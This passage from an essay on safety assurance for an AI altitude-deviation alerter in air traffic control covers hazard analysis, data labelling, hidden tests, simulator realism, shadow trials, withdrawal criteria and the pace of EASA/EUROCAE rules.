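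The alerter fails at this stage if it can't detect that it has left its stated conditions, or if those conditions exclude the situations where controllers need it most. Keane and colleagues leave emergency, military and police aircraft out of the data for Bluebird's digital twin. This is reasonable for training agents on ordinary civil traffic, but an alerter with the same exclusions might stay silent when an aircraft loses cabin pressure and descends without a clearance.

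Next, the team looks for hazards and for protection against each one. A wrong altitude from the transponder is a difficult hazard because the alerter, the controller's display and the conflict alert all use that altitude, so the team can't count the conflict alert as an independent backup. Any serious hazard without a real backup is a failure unless the developer changes the design or the regulator explicitly accepts the risk.

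The hazard analysis also sets the limits for later stages. In this example, the alerter must catch at least 95% of real deviations and raise no more than one false alarm a week. If the sector has 20 real deviations a year, an alerter that just meets these limits would produce about 19 true alarms and 52 false ones, so roughly one alarm in four would be true. With one false alarm a day, the share would fall to one in 20.

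#### Data

The training data needs correct labels. Keane and colleagues describe a common error in UK records, where the system stores "descend when ready" as "descend now". They correct it by using radar to measure how long the pilots waited. Without this correction, the alerter would learn from records in which pilots appear to ignore instructions for several minutes.

Even a small error rate in the clearance records matters when real deviations are rare. If controllers give 100,000 altitude clearances a year in this sector, one in 200 is recorded wrongly, and aircraft really deviate 20 times, the data will contain 500 false deviations and 20 real ones. A model trained on this data could mostly learn to recognise typing errors.

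Independent reviewers should check a sample of the labels against radio recordings. The data fails if many of the labeled deviations aren't real, or if it has gaps in conditions the alerter is supposed to cover, such as winter winds or a new aircraft type.

#### Hidden tests

An independent team should hold the test cases, which include whole storms, and never show them to the developers.

To show with 95% confidence that the alerter catches at least 95% of real deviations, testers need to see it catch 59 in a row, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one. Even 59 would take all the deviations from about three years in this sector, so the developers would have to train the model on deviations from other sectors and on staged ones.

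Staged deviations allow more variety than real ones. Testers can alter recorded climbs so the aircraft overshoots by different amounts, or ask pilots in a simulator to select the wrong altitude. They should also include harmless cases that look alarming, such as a fast climb that levels off at the last moment. They should report results for real and staged deviations separately, because a high score on hundreds of staged cases can hide a low score on real ones.

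The alerter fails if it does not meet its limits, or if it does much worse on real deviations than on staged ones. It also fails if it is no better than the two fixed rules, since they would be easier to approve and maintain. If the developers adjust the model after seeing the results, the testers need new cases.

#### Simulation with controllers

Controllers then use the alerter in a simulator. Some runs should include deviations that it misses, to check whether controllers still notice them. The share of deviations that someone catches in time is:

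d + (1 − d) × c

Here d is the share that the alerter catches, assuming controllers act on its alerts, and c is the share of the rest that controllers notice on their own. Suppose controllers catch 80% without the alerter. If the alerter catches 95%, and controllers rely on it so much that they notice only 20% of the rest, the total is 96%, still a large improvement. But if the alerter catches only 70%, with the same reliance, the total falls to 76%, so the sector was safer without it.

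The tool therefore fails if the total is below 80%, no matter how much the controllers like it. It also fails if hurried responses to false alarms cause more conflicts.

#### Is the simulator realistic enough?

These results are only useful if simulated aircraft behave enough like real ones. Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case for Bluebird's digital twin to show how researchers could establish this. The case's main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses of training and testing AI agents.

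The case follows the data through four steps: the records of real traffic, the twin's copy of those records, the twin's predicted flight paths, and the agents. Researchers compare the output of each step with the step before, which helps them find where an error began. For example, if they replay a recorded flight without predicting anything and the replay differs from the record, the prediction program did not cause the difference.

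This has revealed some simplifications. The twin can't yet simulate aircraft in holding patterns, and if a controller tells a pilot to fly at a certain speed "or greater", the simulated aircraft flies at exactly that speed.

The published measurements compare simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s with real ones that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Quantity | Largest gap between the distributions | Average shift needed to match them |
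|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Descent rate, upper part | 0.145 | 180 feet a minute |
| Descent rate, lower part | 0.149 | 187 feet a minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The middle column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A value of 0.158 could mean that 60% of real descents but only 44% of simulated ones finish within a certain time. The last column is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other.

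Both distances compare groups of flights, so they can miss errors on individual flights. If two real aircraft descend at 1,500 and 2,500 feet a minute and the simulator swaps the rates, both distances are zero, although each aircraft's rate is off by 1,000 feet a minute. The typical error for an individual flight is therefore at least as large as the figure in the last column, and may be much larger.

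Whether 180 feet a minute is acceptable depends on the use. It adds up to 90 feet over the alerter's 30 seconds, well below the 300-foot limit, but 900 feet over five minutes, almost the whole vertical separation minimum. The same simulator might be good enough to test this alerter but not a program that plans several minutes ahead.

Keane and colleagues check whether the distributions appear similar and whether each version of the twin improves on the last, but they set no pass mark for these distances. They do set a minimum for the twin's average predictions, which must be more accurate than those of BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance. They also want 95% of real flights to fall inside the range that the twin predicts for 95% of flights. If only 80% did, the predicted range would be too narrow, and a test in the twin would include too little of the variation found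 in real flights.

The assurance case for the twin is unfinished by its own account, and it does not yet claim that the twin is assured. It also leaves open whether a simulator can be assured separately from the agents that train in it. For the alerter, the regulator should require the team to set pass marks before seeing the results.

#### Shadow trial

The next step is a shadow trial, in which only the researchers see the alerts. This kind of trial suits an alerter better than an agent that gives instructions, because an alerter needs no response from the aircraft. Afterwards, reviewers listen to the radio calls and check the altitudes, including for flights that caused no alert.

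Live data brings problems that may not show up in recorded data. If a position is 12 seconds old, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute is now 400 feet higher. Keane and colleagues plan to monitor this delay in Bluebird's shadow mode and to compare the live feed with the historical records for the same period. Their live system will also have to use weather forecasts instead of the corrected weather data available later.

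A year-long trial would cover every season. To pass, the alerter must raise no more than 39 false alarms in that year, which would give testers 95% confidence that the long-term average is below one a week. It also fails if data often arrives too late, or if reviewers find a type of deviation that it keeps missing.

#### Limited use

Controllers would first use the alerter in one sector during quiet periods, with normal staffing and the existing safety nets still on. Quiet periods produce few deviations, so this stage mainly tests whether the alerter interferes with controllers' work. If it doesn't, controllers can start using it at busier times.

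The trial should stop if controllers regularly switch the alerter off, or if a false alarm leads to an instruction that creates a conflict. It should also stop if managers use the alerter to justify more flights or fewer staff before the evidence supports either, because controllers would then have more work than they can handle if the alerter were switched off.

#### Monitoring and withdrawal

EASA asks applicants how they will detect worsening performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse after a system enters service. The provider should decide before approval under what conditions it would withdraw the system, because those conditions will be harder to agree on once people depend on it.

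Suppose the alerter averaged three false alarms a month in its trial. If nothing has changed, nine or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 20 years. If that happens, the provider should investigate and, if it can't quickly find a harmless cause, switch the alerter off.

Misses would be too rare to track with a monthly statistic, because a 95% catch rate means about one a year. The provider should investigate each miss, and suspend the alerter after any that leads to a loss of separation. It should also suspend the alerter if a radar or software update changes its input and the tests have not been repeated with the new input. Controllers would need to practise regularly without the alerter so that they can work safely when it is switched off.

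### Should a model keep learning in use?

Work on ED-324 has concentrated on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, according to Lanzi and colleagues. Keane and colleagues note that both EASA and the FAA consider learning during operation incompatible with current certification. An advantage of freezing a model is that controllers use the same version that was tested.

A model that keeps learning could also learn to treat a danger as normal. If more and more aircraft overshoot their cleared altitude by a few hundred feet, the model may stop sounding alerts. But a frozen model becomes outdated as routes, aircraft and procedures change. Bluebird's model of flight paths, for example, was trained on traffic from July to September 2019.

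Developers can freeze the model in use and train a new version separately. They would put the new version through fresh hidden tests, then run it in shadow beside the old one. If the two versions' outputs differed on one flight in 1,000, this sector would have about 12 such flights a month, few enough for people to review them all. But people would also have to look for cases that both versions miss.

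Lanzi and colleagues warn against applying assurance methods for ordinary trained models to generative AI or reinforcement-learning agents, which can fail in different ways. EUROCAE plans a separate document on reinforcement learning for June 2027. EUROCAE (2026) reported that panellists at its 2026 symposium agreed that ED-324 accommodates the "adaptive and data-driven nature of AI". Their agreement does not amount to approval of models that change themselves during a shift.

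### Do explanations count as evidence?

EASA asks for explanations that suit the situation and the recipient. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black-box" systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. People who have to act on a system's advice have good reason to ask how the system arrived at it.

Explanations can also help testers find errors, as the display marks did in Bluebird's studies with controllers.

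But a clear explanation can be wrong. A reason such as "climbing too fast to level off" sounds convincing even if the alert came from a quirk in the data. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher cited by Stroeve and colleagues, warns that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether to trust it.

Testers can check this explanation by reducing the climb rate in the input and leaving everything else the same. If the alert stays on at a gentle climb, climb rate wasn't the real reason, or not the only one. An explanation that passes many such checks is good evidence that controllers can use the alert sensibly. Testers still need to measure how often the system misses abnormal situations, because there is no explanation to check when no alert sounds.

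### Do strict rules delay tools that would prevent accidents?

Delaying an effective alerter allows incidents that it could have prevented. If it would prevent one serious incident every two years in each of ten sectors, a four-year delay would allow 20. ED-324 has taken more than seven years so far, and ACAS X shows that even a well-tested system can take years to enter service. EASA accepts that some AI tools bring safety benefits that conventional methods can't.

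Yet nobody knows how many incidents a tool will prevent until someone has tested it. A tool that performs well in a developer's report may be like the 70% alerter in the example, which made the sector less safe. If so, approving it quickly would lead to more incidents.

Safety improvements also arrive late for reasons other than strict AI rules. The vehicle transponders missing at LaGuardia were conventional technology that the FAA had recommended but not required.

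A sensible compromise, which EASA also proposes, is to ask for more evidence the more people rely on a system. Under EASA's approach, a tool may need no separate qualification if people fully and independently check its output, but it should have to qualify if they rely on that output without checking it. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", so a developer can't avoid the tests just by having the controller click to approve the output.

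The altitude alerter could reasonably enter limited use on much less evidence than an agent that instructs aircraft, because controllers can switch it off and keep working as before. The shadow trial is the longest stage in the example, but it adds no risk to flights. Providers could start it while EASA and EUROCAE finish their documents, and use that time to collect some of the evidence regulators need.
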